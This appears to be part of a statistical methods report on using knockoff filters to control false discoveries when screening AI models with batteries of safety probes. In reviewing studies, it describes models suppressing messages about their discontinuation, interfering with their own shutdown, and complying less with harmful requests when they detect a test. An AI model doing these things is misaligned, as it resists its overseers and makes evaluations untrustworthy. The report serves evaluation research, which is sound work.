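Other models' results can help the filter only once every hypothesis has a W statistic, and a W statistic needs a control. An evaluator could get one in at least four ways:

| Control | Null hypothesis | W statistic |
|---|---|---|
| A second random draw of each prompt attribute | The attribute has no effect on failures, given the other attributes | The attribute's importance minus its second draw's |
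| A reference model's runs on the same probe | The target fails no more often than the reference | The target's failures minus the reference's |
| A harmless twin of each harmful prompt | The harmful element does not raise the failure rate | Failures on the harmful prompt minus failures on its twin |
| An artificial copy of each feature of the model's internal activations | The feature does not help to predict failures, given the other features | The size of the feature's regression coefficient minus its copy's |

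They differ in how much the evaluator must assume before she can treat the signs of the nulls as fair coin flips.

### Randomised prompt attributes

An evaluator who writes prompts from a template can let a random number generator fill in the blanks. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues did this for the UK AI Security Institute in *Propensity Inference* (2026). They varied 12 factors, including the date, whether the system prompt gives the AI a goal, and whether the AI faces replacement. They drew each factor independently from a known distribution, with a goal present 89% of the time and eight equally likely dates. They collected 628,653 runs from 23 models in 11 simulated environments, where a model could, for example, suppress a message that recommends discontinuing it.

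The study used Bayesian logistic regression and no knockoffs, but an evaluator could add them to the same design:

1. For each run, draw a second value of every factor from the same distribution, and do not show it to the model.
2. Fit one regression to the 12 real factors and the 12 copies.
3. Subtract each copy's importance from its factor's. The study's own measure of importance, the sum of the absolute coefficients, would do.

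These copies are exact because the factors are independent. The unequal probabilities do no harm as long as the copies use them too.

The copies would also correct for the fact that factors with more values have more chances to look important by luck. Järviniemi and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each of the 253 combinations of model and environment, and checked whether any two values of a factor differed significantly. They did not adjust for the number of pairs compared, which is 28 for the date and one for a yes-or-no factor. A copy of the date also has 28 pairs, so it has as many chances as the real date to look important by luck.

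At $q = 0.1$ the filter needs at least ten positives, so 12 factors are too few for a single regression. For one model, the evaluator could pool the factors from all 11 environments. The study omitted ten combinations of factor and environment, leaving 122 hypotheses. The same factors' effects on the other 22 models could serve as side information, as long as each model gets its own random draws.

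The known distribution must describe the runs that the evaluator analyses, not just the runs she starts. About 6% of the samples in the study failed to complete. If long prompts had crashed more often than short ones, the completed runs would have contained too few of them, and fresh draws from the known distribution would no longer have matched those runs. Järviniemi and colleagues traced over 95% of the recorded errors to outside infrastructure and expect that most occurred before the model produced any output.

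Studies that run every combination of attributes need an extra step. An, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?*, tested whether manipulative prompts make models less truthful. They combined two system prompts with four manipulative styles that could each be on or off, and ran all 32 combinations on the same questions. The attributes in this design are perfectly balanced, but those in a fresh random draw would not be, so the original attributes and the draw are not exchangeable. An evaluator could solve this by keeping one randomly chosen answer out of the 32 for each question. The attributes of the kept answers are then independent coin flips, but she discards 31 of every 32 answers.

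### Evidence from randomised surveys

Political scientists use the same kind of randomisation to study people. In a *conjoint experiment*, respondents choose between invented profiles with randomly drawn attributes. Ham, Imai and Janson (2022), in *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis*, reanalysed two such experiments with the conditional randomisation test, a close relative of knockoffs that Candès and colleagues also proposed. The test redraws one attribute many times from its known distribution, given the others, and calculates its importance each time. If the attribute has no effect, the real data should look like just another redraw. With $B$ redraws, the p-value is

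$$\frac{1 + \text{number of redraws with at least the real data's importance}}{B + 1}.$$

It is valid for any number of respondents, however they make their choices.

In the first experiment, 1,396 US citizens each compared five pairs of immigrants. The usual analysis, which averages an attribute's effect over all the other attributes, found no clear difference between immigrants from Mexico and from Europe (p = 0.27). Ham and colleagues got a p-value of 0.042 with a measure of importance that includes interactions between attributes, and 0.082 without the interactions.

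The survey excluded some implausible profiles. For example, only profiles of immigrants from Iraq, Sudan or Somalia could list fleeing persecution as the reason for immigrating. The redraws had to follow the same rules. If a prompt template forbids some combinations, its knockoff copies would have to exclude them too.

The second experiment tested whether a candidate's gender matters to voters. For congressional candidates, the usual analysis gave a p-value of about 0.9, and the new test gave one just below 0.03. Ham and colleagues had first used the survey's data on presidential candidates to find that party was the attribute that interacts most with gender, and had given that interaction more weight. This side information is safe to use because each congressional candidate's gender is still random, with equal odds, whatever the presidential data show. When they added the same interaction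 to the usual analysis, its p-value was 0.40.

Nobody knows the true answers in these surveys, and p-values of 0.03 and 0.04 are only moderate evidence. The case that the new test has greater power rests more on simulations. When interactions with the tested attribute explained about 30% of the variance, the new test detected the effect about 20 percentage points more often than the usual one. With no interactions, it detected the effect about 3 points less often.

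The randomisation also lets the evaluator draw causal conclusions. Ham and colleagues prove that, when the attributes are randomised, an attribute has no effect on the outcome exactly when it has no association with the outcome given the other attributes. An attribute that the filter correctly flags is therefore a cause of the failures, at least in the environments tested.

Conjoint experiments also work with language models as respondents. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), models chose between hotels with varying attributes, and the main experiment had an 80% chance of detecting effects of roughly 2 to 3 percentage points.

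### The reference model as the control

Randomised attributes help explain failures, but screening a battery requires a hypothesis for each probe. A reference model can provide the control, as in the competition form described earlier, if the evaluator runs it as often as the tested model on every probe.

As an invented example, take a battery of 400 probes with 50 runs per model:

- On 260 probes, both models fail 0.1% of the time.
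- On 100 probes, both fail 6% of the time.
- On 40 probes, the target fails 20% of the time and the reference 4%.

In a typical result, the models tie on 253 probes, and the evaluator drops these. She sorts the other 147 by the size of the difference:

| Difference in failures | Target worse | Reference worse | Positives so far | Negatives so far | (1 + negatives) / positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
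| 8 or more | 23 | 0 | 23 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 7 | 5 | 0 | 28 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 33 | 1 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 38 | 2 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 44 | 6 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | 53 | 14 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 13 | 12 | 66 | 26 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 28 | 27 | 94 | 53 | 0.57 |

At $q = 0.1$, the ordinary filter flags the 38 probes on which the target failed at least five more times than the reference. About 35 of these would be real problems.

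Many probes have the same difference. The ordinary filter has to keep or discard them together, but the adaptive filter can use side information to separate them. Suppose that, among the probes with a difference of 4, it discards three of the four negatives but only one of the six positives. That leaves 43 positives and three negatives, so the estimate is 4/43, or 0.093, and the filter flags 43 probes.

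### Why a safer target does not break the guarantee

If the two models have the same failure probability on a probe and all the runs are independent, W is equally likely to be positive or negative. But the null also includes probes on which the target is safer than the reference. For these probes, the probability that the target fails $d$ more times than the reference must be no greater than the probability that it fails $d$ fewer times.

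Let the target fail with probability $p$ and the reference with probability $r$, and let $X$ and $Y$ be their failures in $n$ runs each. Compare the probability of any pair of counts with that of the same pair swapped. The binomial coefficients cancel, which leaves

$$\frac{P(X=a,\ Y=b)}{P(X=b,\ Y=a)} = \frac{p^a(1-p)^{n-a}\; r^b(1-r)^{n-b}}{p^b(1-p)^{n-b}\; r^a(1-r)^{n-a}} = \theta^{\,a-b}, \qquad \theta = \frac{p/(1-p)}{r/(1-r)}.$$

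Here $\theta$ is the odds ratio. Every pair of counts with a lead of $d$ has the same ratio, $\theta^d$, so adding up the pairs gives

$$P(W = d) = \theta^d\, P(W = -d).$$

If $p \le r$, then $\theta \le 1$, and a lead is never more likely than a deficit of the same size. For example, if the target fails 5% of the time and the reference 10%, then $\theta$ is about 0.47, and a lead of four is about a twentieth as likely as a deficit of four.

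The theorem of Ren and Candès assumes that the sign of each null is a fair coin flip, but it extends to nulls that are less likely to be positive than negative. Suppose a null has probability $c \le 1/2$ of a positive sign, given its magnitude. This is equivalent to fixing its sign as negative with probability $1 - 2c$ and otherwise flipping a fair coin. The earlier proof then applies to the nulls that get a coin flip, and the others only add negatives.

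The target and reference models must get the same number of runs. Suppose both fail 2% of the time, but the target gets 50 runs and the reference gets 100. When their observed failure rates differ by exactly six percentage points, the target has the higher rate 73% of the time.

The prompts must also match. If the 50 runs use 50 different prompts, the argument still holds as long as the target is no worse than the reference on every prompt, not just on average. Suppose the reference fails every prompt 2% of the time, while the target always fails one prompt and never fails the others. Both average one failure in 50 runs, but the target has one more failure than the reference 36% of the time and one fewer only 19% of the time.

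### Ties, and probes that nobody fails

About 235 of the 253 ties in the example are probes that neither model failed. Dropping ties is safe because swapping the two counts leaves a tie unchanged, so knowing which probes tied gives no information about any sign.

Freestone and colleagues also allow breaking ties at random, but this would be a poor choice for safety probes. In the example, it would add about 127 positives and 126 negatives that are pure noise. The ordinary filter would discard these first, but the adaptive filter might keep some because other models failed those probes. It could then flag a probe that the target never failed.

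Capable models often have failure rates of zero on safety probes. In *History Anchors* (2026), models saw a record of three harmful steps and then chose the next action. With a neutral prompt, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 chose no unsafe action in any of the 100 scenarios. Comparing any two of them would give 100 ties and no flags.

Zero counts are common even in environments designed to provoke failures. Järviniemi and colleagues revised their environments until some models misbehaved, but 74 of the 253 combinations of model and environment still had no cases of misbehavior. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 both had none in seven of the 11 environments, with over 300 runs per model in each.

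When most probes tie at zero, the result depends on the few that do not. If nine probes have a positive sign and none has a negative one, the estimated false discovery proportion is 1/9. This is above $q = 0.1$, so the filter flags nothing, even if the target failed all 50 runs on each of the nine probes.

But a reference that almost never fails can also make weak evidence useful. Suppose the target fails once on each of 30 probes, the reference fails once on each of two others, and the remaining 368 tie. The estimate is 3/30, so the filter flags all 30. One failure in 50 runs means little by itself, but if the models were equally safe, we would expect each to fail on about 16 of the 32 untied probes. In *History Anchors*, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose an unsafe action in 76 of the 100 scenarios. With Opus 4.7 as the reference, the estimate would be 1/76, and the filter would flag all 76 scenarios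 from one run each.

A tie at zero failures does not show that the target is safe. A model with a 1% failure rate has a 61% chance of passing all 50 runs, but only a 5% chance of passing all 300. The evaluator can therefore add runs on the tied probes, even until the tie breaks. The odds-ratio argument still holds as long as both models always get the same number of runs and swapping their results would not change when she stops.

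### Harmless twins

Pairing each harmful prompt with a matched harmless one lets the target model serve as its own control, which avoids relying on a reference model that could share the target's faults.

The twin must be a prompt on which the model could fail. If the harmful prompt asks for a weapon recipe and the twin asks for a bread recipe, the answer to the twin will almost never be dangerous. Suppose the model safely refuses every harmful request in 400 pairs, but the judge wrongly marks 2% of the refusals as failures and never marks the bread recipes. With 50 runs per prompt, about 254 harmful prompts will have at least one apparent failure, and no twin will have any. The estimate is then 1/254, so the filter wrongly flags all 254.

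A better twin offers the same unsafe action and changes only the element under test. Järviniemi and colleagues give the example of a model that interferes with its own shutdown. This behavior could show a drive for self-preservation, or only that a carefully built prompt can get a model to do almost anything. Comparing versions of the prompt with and without a threat to the model helps distinguish these explanations.

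*PropensityBench* (2025) comes close to this design. Its scenarios include a prohibited tool that would accomplish the task and present it in two ways, one with a harmless-sounding name. For each scenario, W could be the number of times the model uses the tool under the harmless name minus the number under the other name. A flag would mean that the harmless name makes the model more likely to use the tool.

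The two versions in a hand-written pair, though, usually differ in more than the harmful element, such as in length or tone. The odds-ratio argument may still hold for the counts, but a flag shows only that the model fails one version more often, not that the harmful element is the reason.

Searching for prompts that elicit misbehaviour can create the same problem. Suppose an evaluator keeps editing a scenario with a threat until the model misbehaves, then removes the threat and sees less misbehaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that we should expect a drop even if the threat doesn't matter, because the evaluator tuned the wording for the version with the threat. They reduced this risk by testing their edits on randomly chosen combinations of factors and randomly chosen models.

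Random assignment can produce an exact knockoff. The evaluator writes two versions of a scenario, such as two office inboxes, and flips a coin to decide which one gets a message threatening the AI. If the message has no effect, the coin alone determines the sign of W, even if the model fails more often with one inbox than the other. The inboxes should still be similar, because a large difference between them would put random signs among the largest values of |W| and make the filter less likely to flag anything.

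### Copies of internal activations

The last kind of control applies to features inside the model, such as how strongly a layer's activations point in a particular direction. The evaluator records these features for each prompt and looks for those that help predict an unsafe answer. She has to estimate the features' distribution because nobody chose it.

The simplest approach treats the features as jointly normal with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Candès and colleagues show that the copies can then be drawn from a normal distribution with mean and covariance

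$$\mu = X - X\Sigma^{-1}\mathrm{diag}(s), \qquad V = 2\,\mathrm{diag}(s) - \mathrm{diag}(s)\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\mathrm{diag}(s).$$

For features with variance 1, $1 - s_j$ is again the correlation between feature $j$ and its copy. Take two such features with a correlation of 0.5. We can set both values of $s$ to 1, and the copy of the first feature is then

$$\tilde X_1 = -\tfrac{1}{3}X_1 + \tfrac{2}{3}X_2 + \text{noise with variance } \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

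This copy has variance 1, a correlation of 0.5 with the second feature and no correlation with its own original. If the two features had a correlation of 0.9, the largest equal values of $s$ would be 0.2, so each copy would have a correlation of 0.8 with its original, which reduces power.

W can again come from a Lasso regression, here with the absolute coefficients as importance scores and a penalty chosen by cross-validation.

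The copies are exact only if the estimated distribution is correct. Barber, Candès and Samworth (2019), in *Robust inference with knockoffs*, prove that the possible increase in the FDR is proportional to the errors in estimating each feature's distribution given the others. Their bounds cover the worst case, so the actual increase may be much smaller. But they cite examples with extreme values where matching only the means and correlations failed to control the FDR. Activation features that are zero on most prompts and large on a few could cause a similar failure.

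The theory of Barber and colleagues requires an estimate that does not depend on the data under test. An evaluator could get one by recording activations on many other prompts from the same population, without scoring the answers.

A flag here means less than it does for a randomised attribute. It means the feature helps to predict failures, not that changing the feature would prevent them.

### Which controls are fair by design?

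The evaluator's random draws make randomised attributes exchangeable with their copies, regardless of how the model behaves. The same is true of twins when a coin flip determines which version gets the harmful element.

With a reference model, equal numbers of independent runs on the same prompts are enough to justify the odds-ratio argument. But the evaluator has to assume that the runs are independent and that the judge treats both models alike, and either assumption can fail.

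Hand-written twins and activation copies rely more on unverified assumptions, namely that the twins differ only in the harmful element and that the distribution estimated for the activ
copies is close to the true one.

The reference model seems the best choice for screening a large battery because it provides a hypothesis for every probe and evaluators can use it without rewriting any prompts.

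## What happened when knockoffs were tried on language models?

No published study seems to have tested a reference model as the knockoff control for a battery of safety probes. Studies of knockoffs on language models have instead used machine-made controls, such as paraphrases and random copies of internal features. In two of these studies, the researchers knew the origin of the texts, so they could count the false flags. In both, the FDR stayed at or below its target in some settings and exceeded it in others.

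### Paraphrases as knockoff copies

A copyright holder may want to know which of its texts a developer used to train a language model. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Approach for Controlled Training Data Detection*, treat each text as a hypothesis. The null is that the model did not train on the text, and the knockoff copies are paraphrases:

1. A separate language model writes ten paraphrases of the text. The model under test must not write them, because its paraphrases could reflect what it learned in training.
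2. For the text and each paraphrase, the auditor calculates the size of the gradient, which measures how strongly the model's parameters would change if it trained on that version. A small gradient suggests that the model already knows the text, so the score is minus the gradient's size.
3. W is the text's score minus the average score of its paraphrases. The stopping rule is the usual one, with the added 1.

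Hu and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on part of each of three text collections, then tested whether the filter could pick out those texts. With a target FDR of 10%, the results were as follows, with power in brackets:

| Collection | GPT-2 | Pythia-1.4B | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA (Wikipedia events) | 19.7% (86.9%) | 23.0% (99.8%) | 19.3% (95.8%) |
| XSum (news summaries) | 23.8% (100%) | 10.9% (99.5%) | 10.1% (99.0%) |
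| BBC articles | 10.1% (34.9%) | 7.1% (98.0%) | 6.7% (97.3%) |

The FDR was within the target in two of the nine cases and less than a percentage point above it in three. In the remaining four, it was about double the target. Two larger models, tested only on the BBC articles, had FDRs of 10.3% (Pythia-6.9B) and 7.7% (Mistral-7B).

Hu and colleagues blame the paraphrases. A text and its paraphrase are swappable only if nothing but training could make one score as more familiar than the other. But people wrote the originals, while a small model with a high randomness setting wrote the paraphrases. If the tested model assigns higher probability to human wording, even texts it was not trained on will tend to score as more familiar than their paraphrases.

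To test this explanation, they kept only a subset of the unseen texts, chosen to make the W statistics more symmetrical around zero. The filter then controlled the FDR better, even at targets below 10%. This supports the theory, but an auditor could not do the same, because that requires knowing which texts the model had never seen.

An outside comparison also found too many false flags. In *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report results on WikiMIA with Pythia-1.4B at a target FDR of 5%. The paraphrase method had an FDR of 13.1%, and their own method had 4.9%. For this comparison, their method used the same W statistic but compared each text's W with those of texts known to be unseen. If unseen texts tend to beat their paraphrases, the comparison texts do too, and the bias cancels. W was therefore still useful even though the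 assumption that it is symmetrical around zero had failed. However, their method requires similar texts that the auditor knows the model has not seen.

Averaging the ten paraphrases creates a separate problem. The proof by Hu and colleagues assumes that the ten differences between the text's score and its paraphrases' scores have independent signs, but they all include the text's own score. Suppose every version of an unseen text, original or paraphrase, independently scores 0 with probability 90% and -10 with probability 10%. The original is then swappable with any single paraphrase, but compared with the average of ten, it gets a positive W 59% of the time and a negative W only 10% of the time. The earlier rule for several controls, which counts a win only when a text beats all its controls, avoids this problem.

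The averaging is probably not the main cause of the excess false flags, though. When Hu and colleagues used a single paraphrase, the FDR still exceeded the target in the same seven cases.

The power was high partly because the task was easy. The models had just trained on the texts for three full passes, or ten for GPT-2. Ordinary training data is much harder to detect. When *OLMo-Detect* (2026) matched training texts with similar texts that the model had not trained on, the best existing detector reached an AUC of only 0.68.

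### Rewrites as knockoff copies

*A Distribution-Free Framework for Rewrite-Based Human-text Detection via Knockoff Filtering* (Liu, 2026) uses a similar control to separate human from machine writing. The null hypothesis is that an AI wrote the text, and the knockoff copy is a rewrite by Google's Gemma model. Rewriting should make a person's text more machine-like but should not consistently change an AI's text.

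A flag therefore means that a person probably wrote the text. The guarantee limits the share of AI texts among those flagged, but it does not protect a student whose own essay the filter fails to flag.

For AI texts to be swappable with their rewrites, it is enough that

$$P(T)\,K(R \mid T) = P(R)\,K(T \mid R),$$

where $P(T)$ is the probability that the source model writes text $T$, and $K(R \mid T)$ is the probability that the rewriter turns $T$ into $R$. Suppose there are only two possible texts, and the source model writes A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time. If the rewriter turns A into B 10% of the time, it must turn B into A 40% of the time. A real rewriter has no reason to match the source model's habits this closely, especially when it is a different model. Liu acknowledges that no rewriter meets the condition exactly.

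The experiments covered 19 domains, such as law, sport and product reviews, with AI texts from four source models. They used three existing scores. The likelihood score measures how much more probable a small language model finds the rewrite than the original. The L2D and ImBD scores come from models trained to tell human text from machine text. To correct for bias, Liu took the average W of known AI texts in one domain and subtracted it from every W in another. At a target FDR of 20%, the averages for two source models were:

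| Score | AI texts with positive W (GPT-3.5) | FDR, GPT-3.5 | FDR, GPT-4o | Power, GPT-3.5 | Power, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2D | 30.8% | 17.3% | 16.9% | 83.3% | 82.5% |
| Likelihood | 49.9% | 20.2% | 18.2% | 22.0% | 28.4% |
| ImBD | 46.6% | 21.6% | 22.2% | 68.2% | 64.9% |

Across all four source models, Liu reports FDRs of 16% to 28% for L2D and ImBD. These are averages over domains, so the FDR in some domains may be higher.

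Only 30.8% of L2D's nulls were positive, far from the 50% that sign symmetry requires. But a shortage of positive nulls usually makes the filter more cautious, which is consistent with L2D's FDR being below the target. ImBD is harder to explain, because its FDR was above the target even though slightly fewer than half of its nulls were positive.

Skewed scores could produce this result. The filter starts from the largest magnitudes, so the signs must be balanced there and not just overall. If 30% of a group of null scores are positive and the group's mean is zero, the positive scores must average 7/3 the magnitude of the negative ones. The nulls with the largest magnitudes could then be mostly positive, and subtracting a mean would not fix this.

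The likelihood score was the closest to balanced, but partly because of tuning. Liu found that the null scores were very lopsided when the Gemma model that wrote the rewrites also calculated the likelihoods, so Liu switched to a smaller model for the likelihoods.

### Random copies of internal features

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied the filter to features inside a language model. A sparse autoencoder is a network that converts a language model's internal activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The autoencoder for one layer of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, has 32,768 features. Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation and recorded their activations on 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative.

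The nulls, the normally distributed copies and the Lasso-based W statistics were much like those for activation copies in the last section, but with the sentence's label instead of the model's failures. At $q = 0.1$, the filter selected 129 features.

Nobody knows which of the 512 features matter, so the study cannot show whether the FDR was near 10%. It also used only one random seed, and so only one set of copies. In the genetic studies described earlier, the lists changed noticeably from one set of copies to the next.

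The normal distribution describes sparse features poorly. The feature with the third-highest W was active on only 5.2% of the sentences and zero on the rest. A normally distributed copy is practically never exactly zero, so the feature is easy to tell from its copy. The theorem therefore does not guarantee the 10% limit, although the true FDR could still be close to it. The abstract calls the normal distribution a stand-in, but the paper's list of contributions includes a guarantee that does not assume normality.

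Enkhbayar also draws several conclusions that would not follow even from perfect copies:

- **That at most 10% of the 129 discoveries are false.** The FDR limits only the average, not the false share of one list.
- **That about 75% of the features are noise or spurious.** The filter did not select them, but that does not make them null. Of the 512 features, 332 had a positive W and at most 180 a negative one. Null features should split about evenly, so the difference of at least 152 suggests that more than 129 features matter.
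- **That features with strongly negative W statistics are misleading.** Null features also lose to their copies, by luck.
- **That a ratio of 5.4 between the average W of the selected features and the average magnitude of the others shows clear separation.** Selecting the highest values guarantees some separation. Taking the top quarter of normally distributed noise would already give a ratio of about 2.

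The classifier's accuracy of 77.4% is weak support too, because Enkhbayar measured it on the sentences used for training.

Keeping only highly active features does not bias the signs, because the selection did not use the labels. But it removed more than 98% of the features before the test began. That could be a serious loss when searching for the causes of unsafe behaviour, because a feature linked to a rare failure may seldom be active.

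### Testing whole groups

*Split Group Knockoffs*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, extends the filter to groups of related effects and allows a linear transformation first, such as taking differences. For example, an auditor could compute the differences between several models' results in each school subject and test each subject as one group. The null hypothesis would be that none of the group's differences is real.

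The usual exchangeability argument fails after such a transformation, so *Controlling the False Discovery Rate in Transformational Sparsity* (2021), which introduced the version for single effects, uses a different supermartingale proof. *Gold after Randomized Sand* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) later developed a model-X version. *Split Group Knockoffs* proves FDR control for groups and applies the method to an audit of language models. In the audit, disagreement between models was concentrated in subjects with more complex meaning and reasoning.

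A safety evaluator could use hazard categories as the groups, but a flag would then only point to a problem somewhere in the category. A dozen categories may also be too few for the filter to flag any at $q = 0.1$.

### Shuffled decoys in an audit of failures

The study most like a safety screen is *Measurement Under Selection*, whose permutation test was described earlier in this report. Its main method, JANUS, looks for properties of a question that go with a higher or lower error rate. It creates decoys as controls by shuffling the properties' labels among the questions. It then pools the decoys, rather than pairing each property with its own, to estimate how many properties would pass a threshold by chance. Finally, it uses separate questions to check any properties that pass.

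The researchers ran JANUS on answers from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. In a test with a built-in difficulty, the model's error rate was 65% on questions that needed a long chain of lookups and 7.5% on the others. JANUS confirmed six patterns, five of them related to the long chains. It confirmed no patterns on two public benchmarks.

JANUS has no FDR guarantee. To measure false reports, the researchers shuffled the errors so that no real patterns remained and repeated the audit 50,000 times. They aimed for an estimated false share of at most 10%:

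| Audit | Properties | Decoys | Any false pattern, JANUS | Any false pattern, Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in difficulty | 10 | 200 | 11.0% | 5.4% |
| MuSiQue | 7 | 100 | 9.9% | 6.6% |
| LongBench v2 | 41 | 100 | 23.0% | 4.6% |

These figures are for the first stage. The check on separate questions reduced them to between 2.6% and 8.5% for JANUS and about 1.5% for Benjamini–Hochberg.

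JANUS's estimate leaves out the 1 that the knockoff filter adds to the decoy count, so a LongBench property that beats all 100 decoys has an estimated false share of zero and passes. If all 141 scores were independent draws from the same distribution, one of the 41 real properties would score highest 29% of the time. Adding the 1 would raise the estimate for a single property to 41/100, far above the 10% limit. Using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 lowered the rate of false patterns from about 23% to 9.8%.

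JANUS also missed most moderate effects. In simulations with 115 to 160 questions, it confirmed real differences of 5 to 15 percentage points less than 10% of the time. The difference had to be about 37 points in two of the set-ups, and 47 in the third, for JANUS to confirm it 80% of the time.

### No trial of the adaptive filter on safety probes

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of the adaptive knockoff filter on safety probes. Hu and colleagues, Liu, and Enkhbayar all ordered their hypotheses by the magnitude of W alone, so their results provide no evidence about side information.

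Zhimei Ren, who developed the adaptive filter with Candès, has since co-written a paper on a related problem, *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2026). It mentions finding the language models that beat a baseline as one use for its method. The method chooses which hypothesis to collect more data on next, but uses e-values (measures of evidence that average at most 1 under the null) instead of knockoffs. The paper's experiments with real data used joke ratings and watermarked text.

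Computing power is unlikely to be an obstacle to a trial. Hu and colleagues ran each of their experiments on a single graphics card, and a safety battery would need only failure counts, not gradients.

The problems with paraphrases and rewrites apply most to harmless twins, especially those written by a language model. A reference model answers the same prompts as the target, so an imperfect copy of the prompt cannot bias the comparison. It is still unknown whether the signs of null probes are balanced and how much other models' results would add. To measure the FDR, a trial would need probes with known answers, for example from a target model that researchers had deliberately trained to fail some of them.

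## Where does exchangeability fail for model behaviour?

The paraphrase and rewrite experiments went wrong mainly because the null signs were not fair coin flips. The same can happen with safety probes, whose null signs may be positive more often than negative, depend on one another or not be random at all. Activation copies carry a further risk because the evaluator has to estimate the distribution they are drawn from.

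### How much damage does a tilt do?

Suppose the null signs are independent, but each is positive with probability at most $c$, for some $c > 1/2$. The earlier proof bounds the FDR by $q$ times the expected value of $M = V^+/(1+V^-)$ when the filter stops, where $V^+$ and $V^-$ count the remaining positive and negative nulls.

First let every null have the same probability $c$. Given the two counts, every arrangement of the signs is still equally likely, so the calculation for one discard doesn't change. Only the starting value does:

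$$\mathbb{E}[M_0] = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \binom{n}{i} c^i (1-c)^{n-i}\,\frac{i}{n-i+1} = \frac{c}{1-c}\,(1-c^n).$$

The FDR is therefore at most

$$q \cdot \frac{c}{1-c}.$$

Nulls with a probability below $c$ don't raise the bound, for the same reason given in the earlier argument about a safer target. The bound also holds for the adaptive filter, as long as no null's probability exceeds $c$ given the side information. This bound is Deng and Fu's earlier one in different notation.

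| Highest chance of a positive null sign | Highest possible FDR at q = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10% |
| 55% | 12% |
| 60% | 15% |
| 70% | 23% |
| 80% | 40% |
| 90% | 90% |

A large battery can come close to these figures. At $c = 0.6$, when 30 nulls are negative, about 45 are positive, but the filter estimates only about 30 positive nulls.

When W is a difference between two failure counts, a small bias in each run can produce a large tilt in the sign of W. As shown earlier, if the target's odds of failing are $\theta$ times the reference's, a lead of $d$ failures is $\theta^d$ times as likely as a deficit of $d$. If the two models behave equally badly but a measurement flaw raises the target's recorded odds by 20%, the target has the higher count in 55% of comparisons that differ by one failure and 71% of those that differ by five. The tilt is therefore greatest among the large differences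 that the filter flags.

More runs make this worse. With ten times as many runs, chance differences are about three times as large, so a typical difference grows from five to about 16. At that size, 95% of null differences are positive.

### Twins that differ in form

Harmless twins are meant to differ from their harmful prompts in one element only. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, measured what happens when the format differs as well. Five models answered 220 items in both multiple-choice and open-ended form, for 4,400 responses in total:

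| Test | Safe or correct, multiple choice | Safe or correct, open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| BBQ (social bias) | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| Factual recall about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% |

A program extracted the multiple-choice answers and a judge model scored the open-ended ones, so the gaps reflect both format and scoring. A twin in a different format from the original probe would have the same problem.

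In 100 hypothetical null pairs, the harmful prompt is multiple-choice and its twin is open-ended, with failure rates equal to those for BBQ (5.7% and 0.8%). With 50 runs per prompt, about 88 pairs have a positive sign, three have a negative sign and the rest tie. The estimated false discovery rate is (1 + 3)/88, or 0.045, so the filter falsely flags all 88 pairs.

Answer length can mislead in a similar way. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* scores how closely a model's ordinary answers resemble its step-by-step ones. Before adjustment for answer length, the score was large in five of eight control tests on simple arithmetic and factual lookup, which need no long reasoning. After adjustment, it was not significantly positive in seven of the eight.

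When a reference model is the control, both models get the same prompts, so the format doesn't bias the signs, but it can change which model looks worse. Claude Opus 4.6's rate of non-sycophantic answers was 15 percentage points lower than GPT-5.2's in the multiple-choice version of Gringras's sycophancy test and 15 points higher in the open-ended version. A flag therefore applies only to the format that the evaluator used.

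### Models that recognise a test

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from a test or from real use. The AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. In each of the three closed-model families, the newest model did best. These figures measure what models can do when asked, which may be more than they do unprompted.

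A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six open-weight models. A simple classifier could tell test prompts from real conversations using the models' internal activations, with an AUC above 0.7 at each model's best layer. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers to an honesty test gave no sign that the model suspected a test.

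Some of this apparent recognition is only a reaction to format. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, found that such classifiers largely track the layout of benchmark questions. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, used prompts that separate format from purpose. When they asked models directly, the best model reached an AUC of only 0.622, and Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 on ordinary transcripts to 0.508, close to guessing. The cause of the reaction makes little difference to the null signs, which depend on whether the two sides of a contest react differently.

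Nayan and colleagues also measured the effect on behaviour, using 200 harmful requests and 35 open models. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when the prompt said a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it said the situation was real. Calling the situation hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30 points. On harmless prompts that were identical in every condition, the rates differed by an average of only 0.14 points, so random noise doesn't explain the changes.

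Suppose the target and the reference would both comply 18.0% of the time in real use, but the reference treats every probe as a graded test and complies only 13.2% of the time there. When their failure counts differ by five, the target will then have more failures 86% of the time. The resulting flags are false alarms if the null hypothesis is about real use, but correct if it is about behaviour on the test, where the reference really is safer.

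The opposite case may be more common, because the target is usually newer than the reference and may recognise tests better. If it then behaves better on tests, the tilt is negative, which makes the filter more conservative but also hides real problems.

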